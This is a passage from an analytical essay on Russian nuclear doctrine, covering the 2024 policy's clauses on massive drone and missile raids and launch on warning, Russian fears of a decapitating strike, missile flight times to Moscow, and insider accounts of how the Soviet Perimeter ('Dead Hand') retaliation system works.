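### A large drone raid that crosses it

A raid by several hundred drones that enters Russia meets every requirement of 19(e) if it counts as massive. The policy does not require the drones to carry nuclear weapons or threaten anything of strategic value. In the collection of Russian comments by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, Dmitri Trenin considers a massive attack with missiles or drones sufficient grounds for a nuclear strike, regardless of the weapons' capabilities. Vadim Kozyulin, who heads a research centre at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, says some recent events could have served as a pretext for such a strike.

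Oleg Krivolapov of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies thinks the vagueness is intentional and that the Russian leadership will decide, according to circumstances, what counts as "massive" and which targets might justify a nuclear response. No public number exists, but Russian military writing gives some idea of scale. Kaushal and Dolzikova cite a fairly typical Russian estimate of what NATO could use in a regional war: 1,100 to 1,300 aircraft and 1,500 cruise missiles, attacking in five or six waves. The decree does not tie "massive" to that estimate, but if its drafters had something like it in mind, even a very large Ukrainian drone raid would fall well short.

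PISM similarly reads the clause as covering a response to a massive attack on the nuclear forces and the leadership. Paragraph 18 partly supports a narrow reading, because it reserves the right to answer conventional aggression with nuclear weapons only when the aggression creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. If that limit also governs paragraph 19, a drone raid would have to be massive and pose such a threat to justify nuclear use. The policy does not explain how the two paragraphs relate, and one could equally argue that 19(e) would be pointless if every case it covered also had to meet the test in 19(d).

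Russia's conduct supports the narrow reading. Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia with drones for years, and Putin said in an interview published in May 2025 that there had been no need to use nuclear weapons, according to the Russian news site Pronedra. In November 2026, the Institute for the Study of War cited the border-crossing clause and judged that years of Ukrainian strikes and operations in Russia had not made Russian nuclear use more likely, according to a Ukrainian news site's summary.

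In a law journal article that month, Medvedev went beyond the clause. According to Vesti, a Russian state news site, he wrote that a massive use of non-nuclear aerospace weapons capable of causing technological, environmental or social disasters effectively raises the question of pre-emptive nuclear use. He seems to have combined two provisions. His wording on disasters resembles paragraph 15(h), which concerns a danger to be deterred, while the massive attack resembles 19(e), which applies only after the weapons have taken off and crossed the border. "Pre-emptive" fits the published text only in the sense that Russia would use nuclear weapons first.

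### Launch on warning or retaliation after ride-out

Both clauses permit launch on warning. Specialists disagree about whether Russia actually relies on it.

In 2020 Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, wrote that under the policy launch on warning is "the basic response" to nuclear attack, and that Moscow had maintained this posture since the Cold War. He added that many Russian experts consider it too risky because warning systems can malfunction. They would rather ride out an attack and then retaliate, and believe Russia could still annihilate the attacker. According to Trenin, Russian strategists still favour launch on warning because of American missile defences and the prospect of weapons in space. A weakened retaliatory strike would presumably be easier to intercept. Sokov goes further and maintains that Russia's arsenal is not survivable enough to ride out an attack.

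Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, was among those who thought the risk was too high. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2015, he saw no reason to believe that either Russia or the United States had given up any of the three Cold War options: a first strike, launch on warning and retaliation. He urged both presidents to abandon launch on warning and to stop practising it in exercises.

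Podvig disputes the history. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet missile design bureaus fought over which missiles to build, a dispute known as the "small civil war". A high-level commission resolved it by recommending that the Soviet Union ride out an attack before retaliating, which required missiles in hardened silos. Planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had no early-warning radars outside its territory, and satellites added little time for a decision. The finished command system made launch on warning technically possible, but Podvig thinks it would have been extremely risky. Riding out an attack was therefore the main option from the 1970s.

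English-language writers often translate the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechny udar* as launch on warning, but in Soviet planning it meant launch from under attack, after the first warheads had exploded.

Podvig accepts that the 2020 and 2024 clauses clearly indicate the possibility of a launch based only on warning data. But he thinks Russia may have published them to make an attacker less certain, and that they do not show that launch on warning is Russia's preferred option.

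This is a better reading of the document than Trenin's. Paragraph 19 lists data on a launch in (a) and actual nuclear use against Russian territory in (b) without ranking them, and the phrase "basic response" is Trenin's own. A warning could also lead at first to only a preliminary command.

Podvig is less convincing when he says that the reasons for the Soviet choice have not changed, because American weapons have become more accurate, even though geography is the same. Kaushal and Dolzikova describe an improved fuze that allows a lower-yield American submarine warhead to destroy hardened targets; work on it culminated in 2019. They also find that Russian officers wrote much more after 2017 about the danger of an American strike on their nuclear forces, and observe that states with this fear tend towards launch on warning. Russia thus has a stronger motive to depend on warning than the Soviet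 Union had in the 1970s. It is not known whether the General Staff has changed its procedures accordingly.

### Stabilizing or intimidating

Several Russian experts in the collection by Krivolapov and colleagues defend the 2024 revision as good for stability. Dmitry Stefanovich doubts that lowering the threshold for nuclear use is helpful in itself, but thinks the policy may be stabilizing during an acute confrontation. Pyotr Topychkanov praises Russia's openness in preparing and publishing the policy, which he thinks leaves adversaries less room to guess wrong. Prokhor Tebin calls the lowering of the threshold restrained and responsible. Kozyulin agrees that clearer red lines remove some uncertainty, but warns that they leave no free rungs on the "escalation ladder".

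Most of the Western experts quoted by Russia Matters saw the revision as a threat made for political effect. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor, called it a signalling exercise meant to scare people in Europe, and to a lesser extent the United States, out of supporting Ukraine. He thought the short-term probability of Russian nuclear use had not increased. William Alberque, a former arms control director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, described the document as a propaganda tool. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found it so broad that Russia could have published one page saying that the president may authorize nuclear use whenever he thinks it necessary. PISM, a Polish research institute, also regards the document as intimidation.

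The two camps are closer than they appear. Trenin, who comments alongside Stefanovich, states openly that Russia wanted to intimidate its enemy more effectively, and deterrence always involves some intimidation. The camps really disagree over whether the document makes Russian behaviour easier to predict. 19(e) hardly does, because an adversary learns from it that a mass air attack might bring a nuclear response, but not how many drones or missiles make an attack massive. Krivolapov and Tebin reasonably consider such ambiguity useful, but it fits poorly with the claim that the revision drew clear lines.

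### What the clauses mean for automation

The president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither clause orders an automatic response. The clauses matter for automation because they make a report from sensors, software and duty officers a published ground for nuclear use, even if no explosion has confirmed the attack.

Under condition (e), people or machines must also count the objects, distinguish weapons from decoys and aircraft from missiles, and locate them relative to the border. In a raid with hundreds of drones, people could hardly do this without software. Russia has not disclosed which systems would supply the data or who would certify an attack as massive. A program could easily apply a numerical threshold, but the policy contains none, and Krivolapov's account suggests that the leadership wants to keep that judgment for itself.

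A hypersonic glide vehicle can start its flight on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, so whether its launch meets the published conditions could depend on how the warning system classifies it in the first minutes. If the system classifies the launch as ballistic, 19(a) could apply at once, even to a single missile. If it classifies the weapon as a hypersonic vehicle, 19(e) requires a massive launch and a border crossing first.

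Drones also leave more time for checking than hypersonic missiles do. A propeller-driven drone may fly for hours after crossing the border, which gives officers time to confirm what it is and the president time to consult. With hypersonic missiles, Sokov expects that leaders would have to act on the early-warning system's first signals, without a chance to verify them. As a result, he thought in 2020 that further automation of the launch decision was "not out of the question." The 2024 revision does not include such automation, but it adds hypersonic vehicles to the list of weapons whose detection can be grounds for nuclear use.

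## The fear of a strike that kills the leadership

Russian officials seldom explain in public why their country needs a system that can retaliate after its leaders are dead. They talk far more often about the attack that would make one necessary, a decapitating strike. They also speak of a disarming strike, which destroys a country's nuclear weapons before it can fire them.

### From Pershing to Golden Dome

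In December 1979 NATO decided to station Pershing II, an accurate American ballistic missile, in West Germany, and the first ones arrived in late 1983. Soviet officials claimed it could reach Moscow within minutes. The United States put its range at about 1,800 kilometres, which would leave it some 200 kilometres short of Moscow from its bases, but Soviet planners suspected it could fly further. The missile probably strengthened the case for a protected reserve command, though that case did not begin with the missile. A Russian unit history that Podvig reproduces dates the first proposals for Object 1335, the missile forces' reserve command post inside a mountain in the Urals, to 1975–1980.

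Cynthia Roberts, in War on the Rocks, traces the fear to the German invasion of June 1941, from which the Russian military learned not to wait for an enemy to strike first.

Putin's early remarks were more about weapons than leaders. In October 2015 he told the Valdai Club, a yearly forum for foreign and Russian experts, about a "so-called disarming first strike" with precise long-range non-nuclear weapons, according to the transcript in Pressenza's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club*. He presumably meant Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to hit targets anywhere in the world within an hour, which South China Morning Post's *Vladimir Putin says Russia could adopt US pre-emptive strike concept* describes as a long-standing Kremlin concern. When Putin made a similar argument in 2014, a Carnegie Endowment commentary replied that such weapons would not remotely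 approach nuclear ones in destructive power. That is a good answer for missile silos, because there are many of them and destroying each one takes a very accurate hit, but it is weaker for a president who is above ground.

On 30 November 2021, Putin told an investment forum that missiles in Ukraine would reach Moscow in seven to ten minutes, and hypersonic ones in five, according to TASS's *Russia to have sea-based hypersonic weapons as of 2022* (2021). In the same appearance he threatened other leaders with the kind of attack he said he feared, boasting that Russia's own new naval missile would need five minutes to reach "those who issue orders".

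Putin (2022) gave the most detailed figures on 21 February, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Kremlin's English transcript, he said a Tomahawk cruise missile would take less than 35 minutes to reach Moscow, a ballistic missile from Kharkiv seven to eight, and a hypersonic weapon four to five. "It is like a knife to the throat," he said. He was making a case for war, and the United States had no such missiles in Ukraine.

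On 9 December 2022, Putin told reporters in Bishkek that the Americans were developing a disarming strike. TASS's *Russia may borrow US idea of disarming strike* quotes him explaining this as "attacking command and control centers with modern high-tech means". Such an attack is usually called a decapitating strike.

Russian officials then began warning about missiles launched from Germany rather than Ukraine. In 2019 the United States had withdrawn from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, after accusing Russia of violating it. In July 2024 Washington and Berlin announced plans to station long-range American missiles in Germany from 2026. Putin said that these missiles would put "state and military command facilities" within range and take about ten minutes to arrive, according to TASS's *Putin warns about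 Russia’s countermeasures to US missile deployment in Germany*. He compared the plan to the Pershing deployment. That December, Defence Minister Belousov spoke of hypersonic missiles that could reach Moscow in eight minutes, according to The Star's *Russia must be ready to fight NATO in Europe in next decade* (2024). By November 2025 he was saying that a hypersonic missile called Dark Eagle could reach central Russia from Germany in six to seven minutes, according to TASS's *US may deploy missiles capable of reaching Russia in 6-7 minutes* (2025).

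In a joint statement of 8 May 2025, Russia and China objected to weapons near their borders that could carry out "decapitating and disarming strikes" (Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW, 2025). They said an attacker would destroy most of the victim's forces first and then rely on missile defences to intercept a badly weakened retaliation. They called Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, deeply destabilizing. Putin and Xi Jinping renewed the complaint in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

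### How many minutes remain

Flight time is distance divided by average speed, so anyone with a map can roughly check the officials' figures. The table below uses two launch points: Kharkiv, in eastern Ukraine, and Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany chosen only as an example.

A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, or 0.245 kilometres a second. NTD's *Nuclear-Capable Oreshnik Missiles Have Entered Active Service, Moscow Says* repeats official Russian flight times for Oreshnik, the country's new intermediate-range ballistic missile. From the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia, it is said to take 11 minutes to reach the American base at Redzikowo in Poland and 15 to reach Ramstein. Over distances of about 2,070 and 2,760 kilometres, both times imply an average speed of about 3.1 kilometres a second. A ballistic missile needs less speed on a shorter flight, so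 the table uses an assumed speed of 1.5 kilometres a second from Kharkiv. The hypersonic speeds are rough assumptions.

Russia does not publish how long detection and consultation take. The last column subtracts an assumed four minutes: two for sensors and computers to detect and assess the attack, and two for officers to get the leaders on the line.

| Weapon | From | Distance to Moscow | Average speed | Flight time | Left to decide |
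|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | Kharkiv | 650 km | 1.5 km/s | 7 min | 3 min |
| Hypersonic | Kharkiv | 650 km | 2.5 km/s | 4 min 20 s | 20 s |
| Cruise | Kharkiv | 650 km | 0.245 km/s | 44 min | 40 min |
| Ballistic | Ramstein | 2,100 km | 3.1 km/s | 11 min | 7 min |
| Hypersonic | Ramstein | 2,100 km | 3.0 km/s | 12 min | 8 min |
| Cruise, if it had the range | Ramstein | 2,100 km | 0.245 km/s | 2 h 23 min | 2 h 19 min |

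The flight times to Moscow that Putin gave for ballistic and hypersonic missiles launched from Ukraine are realistic. His time for the Tomahawk is too short for a launch from Kharkiv but would fit one from Ukraine's northern border, about 450 kilometres from Moscow.

Belousov's claim that a missile could reach Moscow from Germany in six to seven minutes is doubtful, and Putin's figure of ten minutes was more realistic. To reach Moscow from Ramstein in the time Belousov gave, a missile would have to average 5 to 6 kilometres a second, including the time it spends accelerating. Even from Berlin, about 1,600 kilometres from Moscow, it would have to average roughly 4 kilometres a second. Russia's own missile takes 11 minutes to fly from Kapustin Yar to Redzikowo, nearly the same distance as from Ramstein to Moscow. Defence Matters' *Dark Eagle* finds that public American data on the weapon are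 more conservative than the Russian claims.

The four minutes deducted for detection and consultation matter as much as the missile's speed. If those steps took six minutes, a ballistic missile from Kharkiv would leave one minute for the decision and one from Ramstein would leave five, before counting the time needed to send the order. A fixed deduction is misleading for cruise missiles, which fly so low that ground radars may not detect them until they are close, so the slowest weapon in the table could give the least warning. A hypersonic glider has a smaller advantage of the same kind. It flies lower than a ballistic missile, so radars detect it later, even from Ramstein, where the table shows it arriving no sooner. Satellites should still detect its rocket launch.

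### From short warning to a backup order

Officials have not set out the case for a backup as a formal argument, but their remarks supply most of one:

1. An attacker could hit Moscow within minutes of the first warning.
2. The attack could kill or cut off everyone entitled to order a launch.
3. Without an order, the weapons that survive cannot be used.
4. Russia therefore needs a way for the order to go out without its leaders.

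The claim about short warning is true but mostly not new. A submarine in the Norwegian Sea can be as close to Moscow as Ramstein is, and its missiles would arrive in about the same time. The United States has had such submarines for decades. Keeping American missiles out of Germany would spare Russia some additional weapons, but it would not restore the Russian president's half hour of warning.

It is much less certain that an attack could kill the whole leadership. The attacker would have to find the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff and hit them all at nearly the same moment, and any of them might be in a deep bunker. Trenin nevertheless judged in 2020 that new American intermediate-range missiles in Europe would put Russia's strategic command centres at risk of decapitation. No responsible planner could rule this out, especially if the missiles carried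 nuclear warheads.

Western governments deny planning such a strike. NATO calls itself a defensive alliance, an assurance Putin quoted and rejected in February 2022. Roberts notes that the United States disavowed any intention to return nuclear intermediate-range missiles to Europe. Germany's government only "took note" of Putin's warning in 2024, according to DW's *Germany shrugs off Putin comments on US missiles* (2024). NATO does plan to strike deep inside Russia if Russia attacks it, but YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, lists the targets as bases, depots and arms factories, not the leadership.

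These assurances are probably sincere, but a Russian planner still has to allow for what the missiles could do under a later government. Also, if NATO hit a base that happened to carry communications for the nuclear forces, officers in Moscow might mistake the attack for the start of a decapitating strike.

Another objection to the claim that killing the leaders would prevent a retaliatory order is that submarines and mobile missiles would survive. This is a strong reply to the fear of a disarming strike, because an attacker who missed even a few submarines could expect terrible retaliation. It is a weaker reply to the fear of decapitation, since a submarine crew without an order poses no threat. But surviving forces can wait for hours or days, so the order does not have to leave Moscow within 11 minutes. A successor or officers at a reserve command post could give it later.

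If a strike could kill the leadership, Russia does seem to need some kind of backup, but it could just as well be a general with authority to launch. Roberts writes that Russia's political leaders have traditionally resisted pre-delegating nuclear authority, and this may explain the interest in automation better than missile flight times do. A president who does not trust his generals with standing permission to launch has a reason to prefer a mechanism that only he can enable.

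### Whether a backup makes leaders more patient

A reliable backup might also make accidental war less likely. A president who expects the first warheads to kill him must decide whether to launch before the alarm is confirmed. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether anything explodes.

A simple model makes the reasoning exact. Let *p* be the probability, in the president's judgment, that the alarm is real, and *q* the probability that Russia will still retaliate if he waits and the attack is real. *M* is the harm he attaches to launching on a false alarm, and *F* the harm he attaches to failing to retaliate. Launching at once looks better to him when

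*p* × (1 − *q*) × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *M*.

Suppose he considers starting a nuclear war by mistake and failing to retaliate equally bad. If *q* is 20 percent, he will launch once he is more than 56 percent sure that the attack is real. If a backup raises *q* to 90 percent, that threshold rises to 91 percent. Most people would think the mistaken war much worse, which makes both thresholds higher, but the backup would still raise the threshold.

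The model leaves out missiles in silos. A president who waits may lose them, and a backup order cannot launch destroyed missiles. He will therefore wait only if he thinks enough submarines and mobile missiles will survive. Putin did not sound patient when he described the procedure in December 2022. He said that when the warning system receives a signal of a missile attack, "hundreds of missiles would be launched" and nobody could stop them. He was describing a deterrent, so he had reason to leave out any hesitation, but having a backup had evidently not led him to advertise restraint.

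The backup could also go wrong itself after a president enables it to gain time during a false alarm. For that to happen, it would have to lose contact with the leadership and register nuclear explosions, which are unlikely to coincide by chance in peacetime. In a war the two conditions are not independent, because conventional strikes could cut the communications, and then a single nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, might satisfy the remaining condition.

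A backup reduces the overall danger only if it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes. Suppose that in a crisis, leaders without a backup have a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake, and leaders with one have a 0.2 percent chance. The backup makes that crisis safer only if its own chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.8 percent. These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot estimate the real ones. A backup does give leaders a reason to wait, but that is not enough to establish that any particular backup is safe.

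### Survivable command and automatic launch

Podvig calls survivable command a normal and even essential part of running a nuclear force, and rejects the view that the recent work on Object 1335 shows paranoia. The officials' remarks about decapitation support having a survivable command system, but very little in them supports launching without a human decision. The officials themselves have proposed other remedies.

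In December 2022 Putin suggested that Russia might borrow the American idea of a disarming strike. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, had predicted in 2018 that missiles with six-minute flight times would push Moscow towards pre-emption. In 2024 Putin's answer to the planned missiles in Germany was to deploy comparable Russian ones, and by December 2025 Ryabkov was saying that Russia had been forced to drop its moratorium on such deployments, according to TASS's *Russia to define its response to West’s intermediate-range missile deployment* (2025). In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). The Russian-Chinese statement of 2025 mentions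 artificial intelligence only in a separate passage on cooperation over its military uses, and does not link it to decapitation.

These remarks support the case for automatic launch only if one also assumes that no officer able to give the order would survive, or that the leadership could not rely on the officers who did. Short flight times do not show that either assumption is true. Five minutes gives a president in Moscow very little time to decide, but the crew of a reserve post built to withstand a direct nuclear hit has longer, because its work begins only after the warheads have landed.

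## What insiders have disclosed about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that a launch order could reach its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off from the forces. It kept the system secret, and outsiders know the design from one internal Communist Party memorandum and a handful of men who worked on nuclear command, most of whom first talked in the early 1990s. These sources largely agree about the equipment but disagree about whether a person always had to give the final order.

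The main witnesses on Perimeter spoke under their own names, and some had been responsible for the equipment they described. Ryabikhin therefore understated the evidence when he wrote in 2019 that what is known about the system comes from rumours, mostly in the Western media.

### Korobushin's interview

Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces and responsible for their control systems, so he should have known what the forces had installed. On 10 December 1992, after retiring, he talked for about an hour in Moscow with John Hines, who was interviewing former Soviet officials for a Pentagon study. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains a summary of the conversation that Mishulovich prepared from notes, not a transcript, so the exact wording may not be Korobushin's.

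Korobushin told Hines that a system called the Dead Hand was in place. It would automatically launch every remaining missile, even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and every nuclear command centre. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the pressure of a blast wave) would trigger it, and several command missiles would then send launch codes to the rest. He said "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and was "to be activated only during a crisis".

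Korobushin had a motive to make the system sound unstoppable. Hines had just asked him about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American order that, according to press accounts, envisaged early attacks on the Soviet leadership and its command posts. Korobushin replied that the directive would have been futile, and described the Dead Hand to explain why.

Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the defence department of the party's Central Committee, joined the interview, which took place in his office. He recalled that his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. This weakens Korobushin's reassurance that the system is only for crises, since officials can believe for several years that they are in one. Neither man said that anyone had switched the system on.

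Korobushin also gave timings for an ordinary launch order. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. The order would take 13 seconds to reach all the launch sites, and the missiles would take 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took 10 minutes to decide, the Soviet Union would launch with less than three minutes to spare. He said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. On this account, Perimeter was a reserve in case the leaders did not order a launch in time.

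He called such a launch an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike. But Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) translates a note by Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet official, who used the same term for launch from under attack, after the first warheads have landed. The two insiders gave different meanings to a basic term of Soviet planning, which is a reason to be cautious about any single word in their testimony, including "automatic".

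### Blair's article and Yarynich's correction

The public first heard of the system ten months after Korobushin's interview. On 8 October 1993, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an article in the New York Times, described a secret scheme from the 1970s under which thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, had no direct access to Soviet equipment. His knowledge came from what a New York Times news report, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), called scores of long interviews with officers in charge of the Russian arsenal.

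According to The Independent's summary of Blair's account, the nerve centre was an underground bunker south of Moscow. A coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate it, and sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions. Even in Blair's most alarming version, therefore, people had to turn the system on.

Blair also had evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, the first took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and the second, an R-36M intercontinental missile, from an underground silo in Kazakhstan. Blair identified the launches as an exercise of the doomsday system. If he was right, the first was a command missile whose broadcast launched the second.

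The test is good evidence that the Soviet Union could launch a silo missile by a radio signal from another missile. Trackers abroad can't tell whether an officer or an automatic system fired the first missile, so the test isn't evidence that sensors could start the process.

Some American intelligence analysts told the New York Times that such a system was unlikely but possible. They may not have known that a Pentagon contractor already had Korobushin's account. The public could not compare the two accounts until 16 years later, in September 2009, when the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* announced the release of the interviews.

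*Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, an article by the exiled Russian businessman and opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), identifies Blair's source as Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked directly on Soviet nuclear command and control. Yarynich later made a clarification that changes the meaning of Blair's story. He said that part of the system could work without people, since the command missiles broadcast an order that other missiles carried out by themselves, but officers in a protected post decided whether to launch the command missiles.

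Yarynich kept explaining the system for the rest of his life, in an article he wrote for the New York Times in early 1994, in his 2003 book and in interviews. In March 2009, aged 72, he met a journalist in a Washington restaurant. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* describes him looking over his shoulder and whispering, although the Soviet Union had dissolved 17 years earlier. "The Perimeter system is very, very nice," he said. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

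By that remark he may have meant that no politician or general has to decide alone, in a few minutes, whether an alarm is real, because somebody else can still retaliate later. This fits his clarification better than the reading that a machine decides in their place. His approval of the system matters in judging him as a witness, because believing that Perimeter made the world safer gave him a reason to stress its human safeguard.

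Blair learned of Perimeter from Yarynich, so the two are not independent witnesses. The copy of Yarynich's book that researchers now read online was also Blair's. He lent it to a research centre in California, which digitized it (Dill 2015, in *C3*).

### A designer and a party official

Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a leading Soviet missile research institute from 1976 to 1992, contradicted Korobushin in an interview with Hines on 11 September 1993. In the summary that Hines and colleagues published, again from notes, Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic system, including seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command missiles if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. His director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev,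 the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

According to Surikov, the general who told Hines that the automatic trigger existed had himself persuaded Akhromeev not to build it.

Hines inferred only that the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeev took over the General Staff. Baklanov became a Central Committee secretary in 1988, and Akhromeev left the General Staff at the end of that year. If Surikov had their titles right, Akhromeev turned the trigger down in 1988, when Perimeter had already been in service for some years with people making the decision. But Baklanov had earlier been the minister in charge of the missile industry, and Surikov may have used Baklanov's later title from habit.

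The two men disagreed about Soviet nuclear strategy as well as the trigger. Korobushin believed that nobody on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war, and that the command system was good enough to launch in time. Surikov said the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their communications, launchers and missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively. A designer who trusted the rest of the system so little would want a trigger that depended on as few surviving parts and people as possible.

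The only known document on automatic operation of Perimeter is a memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's defence industry department. Khodorkovsky reports that Belyakov complained in it that a proposal for a fully automatic retaliatory operation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and would have officially notified the adversary. Podvig infers from the complaint that the Soviet Union was not operating the system in automatic mode at the time.

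Belyakov was a party official who supervised the arms industry. He had no part in operating missiles, but he was well placed to know which proposals were making progress. He was writing for Soviet readers about current business, so he had no foreign audience to impress, and he would have had no reason to complain that a mode already in use was receiving too little attention. His memorandum is therefore better evidence than any of the interviews of what the Soviet Union had not adopted when he wrote it. Soviet policy could have changed afterwards.

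Belyakov's option included notifying the adversary, so it had a different purpose from the system the Soviet Union actually had. An automatic system can deter only if the other side knows about it. The American analyst Herman Kahn had explored the idea of a "doomsday machine" in 1960, and Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirized a Soviet one that the Soviets had not yet announced. Perimeter remained secret, so it could not have done much to deter Washington. It could still reassure Soviet leaders, or carry out the retaliation if deterrence failed.

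### How a launch through Perimeter would work

Podvig objects to treating Perimeter and the Dead Hand as the same thing. He uses "the Dead Hand" for the whole Soviet approach to retaliating without a fresh order, and "Perimeter" for only one of many communication systems that can deliver a launch order. There are also many reserve posts that might issue the order, including aircraft, so the bunker south of Moscow in Blair's account and Object 1335 in the Urals may both have been part of the arrangement.

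The accounts by Podvig and Khodorkovsky, combined with details from the interviews, give the following sequence.

1. The leadership issues the preliminary command, which unlocks the network, normally after the early-warning system has detected a missile attack.
2. Officers in a protected reserve post watch their connections to the leadership and the General Staff. As long as either can still give orders, the officers wait for one.
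3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. If contact has disappeared and the sensors have registered explosions, the officers acquire authority to order a launch themselves, and they decide whether to use it.
5. On their order, command missiles take off and fly over the country, broadcasting the coded launch order by radio.
6. Silo missiles that have survived the attack receive the order and launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedure.

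Losing contact with Moscow does not prove an attack, since a broken cable could cut communications just as a destroyed command post would. The system therefore uses sensors to provide separate evidence. Korobushin said they detect light, radioactivity and overpressure, whereas Surikov listed seismic shock, light and radiation. The difference may come from imperfect notes or from two versions of the design. Either combination would rule out most natural events. An earthquake shakes the ground but gives off no flash or burst of radiation, and a thunderstorm produces flashes without radioactivity or a strong blast wave.

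The command missiles also had to survive the attack. Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for other land-based missiles. Blast pressure close to a nuclear explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a warhead would have to land about a quarter nearer to destroy a command missile than an ordinary one. This extra protection was useful but limited, which may be why the Soviet Union built several command missiles and later made some of them mobile.

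The last step is automatic in every account. Someone who heard only that the silo missiles can launch with their crews dead could fairly call Perimeter an automatic launch system, even if officers had decided to launch half an hour earlier.

### The command missiles and the date of service

Korobushin presented Perimeter as an answer to American "flying command centers" that used the president's recorded voice to activate launch commands. He said that in 1977 his side had developed "a similar but better system". He may have confused American command aircraft with an American missile that carried a recorded order. The idea of sending a launch order by missile was not unique to the Soviet Union.

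Khodorkovsky lists four generations of command missile. The designation of the first comes from Ryabikhin.

| Command missile | Missile it derives from | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 15A11 | A version of the UR-100 intercontinental missile | Silo |
| Gorn | Pioneer, an intermediate-range missile | Mobile |
| Sirena | Topol, an intercontinental missile | Mobile |
| Sirena-M, planned for delivery by 2025 | Yars, an intercontinental missile | Mobile |

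A mobile launcher can be hidden from an attacker who knows where the silos are. The change from Gorn to Sirena probably also had a diplomatic cause, because the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its Pioneer missiles. The early command missiles sent the order only to silos. According to Podvig, later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, but he describes automatic launch only for missiles in silos.

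Khodorkovsky says Perimeter entered combat service in January 1985, two months after the test that Blair described. The defence ministry gives 1986, which fits the test less well but may mark a later stage of the system's introduction. Both dates fall after the most tense years of the early 1980s, so most of the night shifts that Kataev remembered came before Perimeter was ready.

### Three cases

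The table applies the conditions to three imagined events. In the first, faulty radar data show two hundred missiles that do not exist, and the leadership sends the preliminary command to gain time. In the second, the leadership sends the command for the same reason a few minutes before real warheads destroy the Kremlin and the General Staff. In the third, a technical fault cuts off a reserve post from Moscow in peacetime.

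| | False radar alarm | Decapitating strike | Communications failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the leadership sent the preliminary command? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the post lost contact with the leadership and General Staff? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have sensors registered nuclear explosions? | No | Yes | No |
| Do the officers have authority to launch? | No | Yes | No |
| What stops a launch through Perimeter? | Contact with Moscow and the absence of explosions | Only a refusal by the officers | The missing preliminary command and the absence of explosions |

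In the false alarm, the two conditions that stop Perimeter do not prevent the president from ordering a launch by the ordinary route on the same faulty data. He might wait if he trusts Perimeter enough.

If the communications failure happens in a crisis, after the leadership has sent the preliminary command, the only signal still missing is a report of explosions from the sensors. A short circuit that produced a false report would then give the officers a complete but mistaken set of signals.

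A decapitating strike, the attack Perimeter was meant to answer, can defeat the system by arriving before the president has sent the preliminary command. The network then remains locked, and Perimeter cannot transmit an order even though the leadership is dead and warheads have exploded. This gap makes Belyakov's proposal easier to understand. Podvig presumes that the leadership would have switched on automatic mode by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, so a surprise attack could no longer arrive before the command.

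But the proposal combined two changes, sending the preliminary command at the start of a crisis and removing the officers. Only the first closes the gap, and the leadership could make it while still leaving the final decision to the officers. Removing them would protect against a different risk, that they might hesitate, refuse or be dead.

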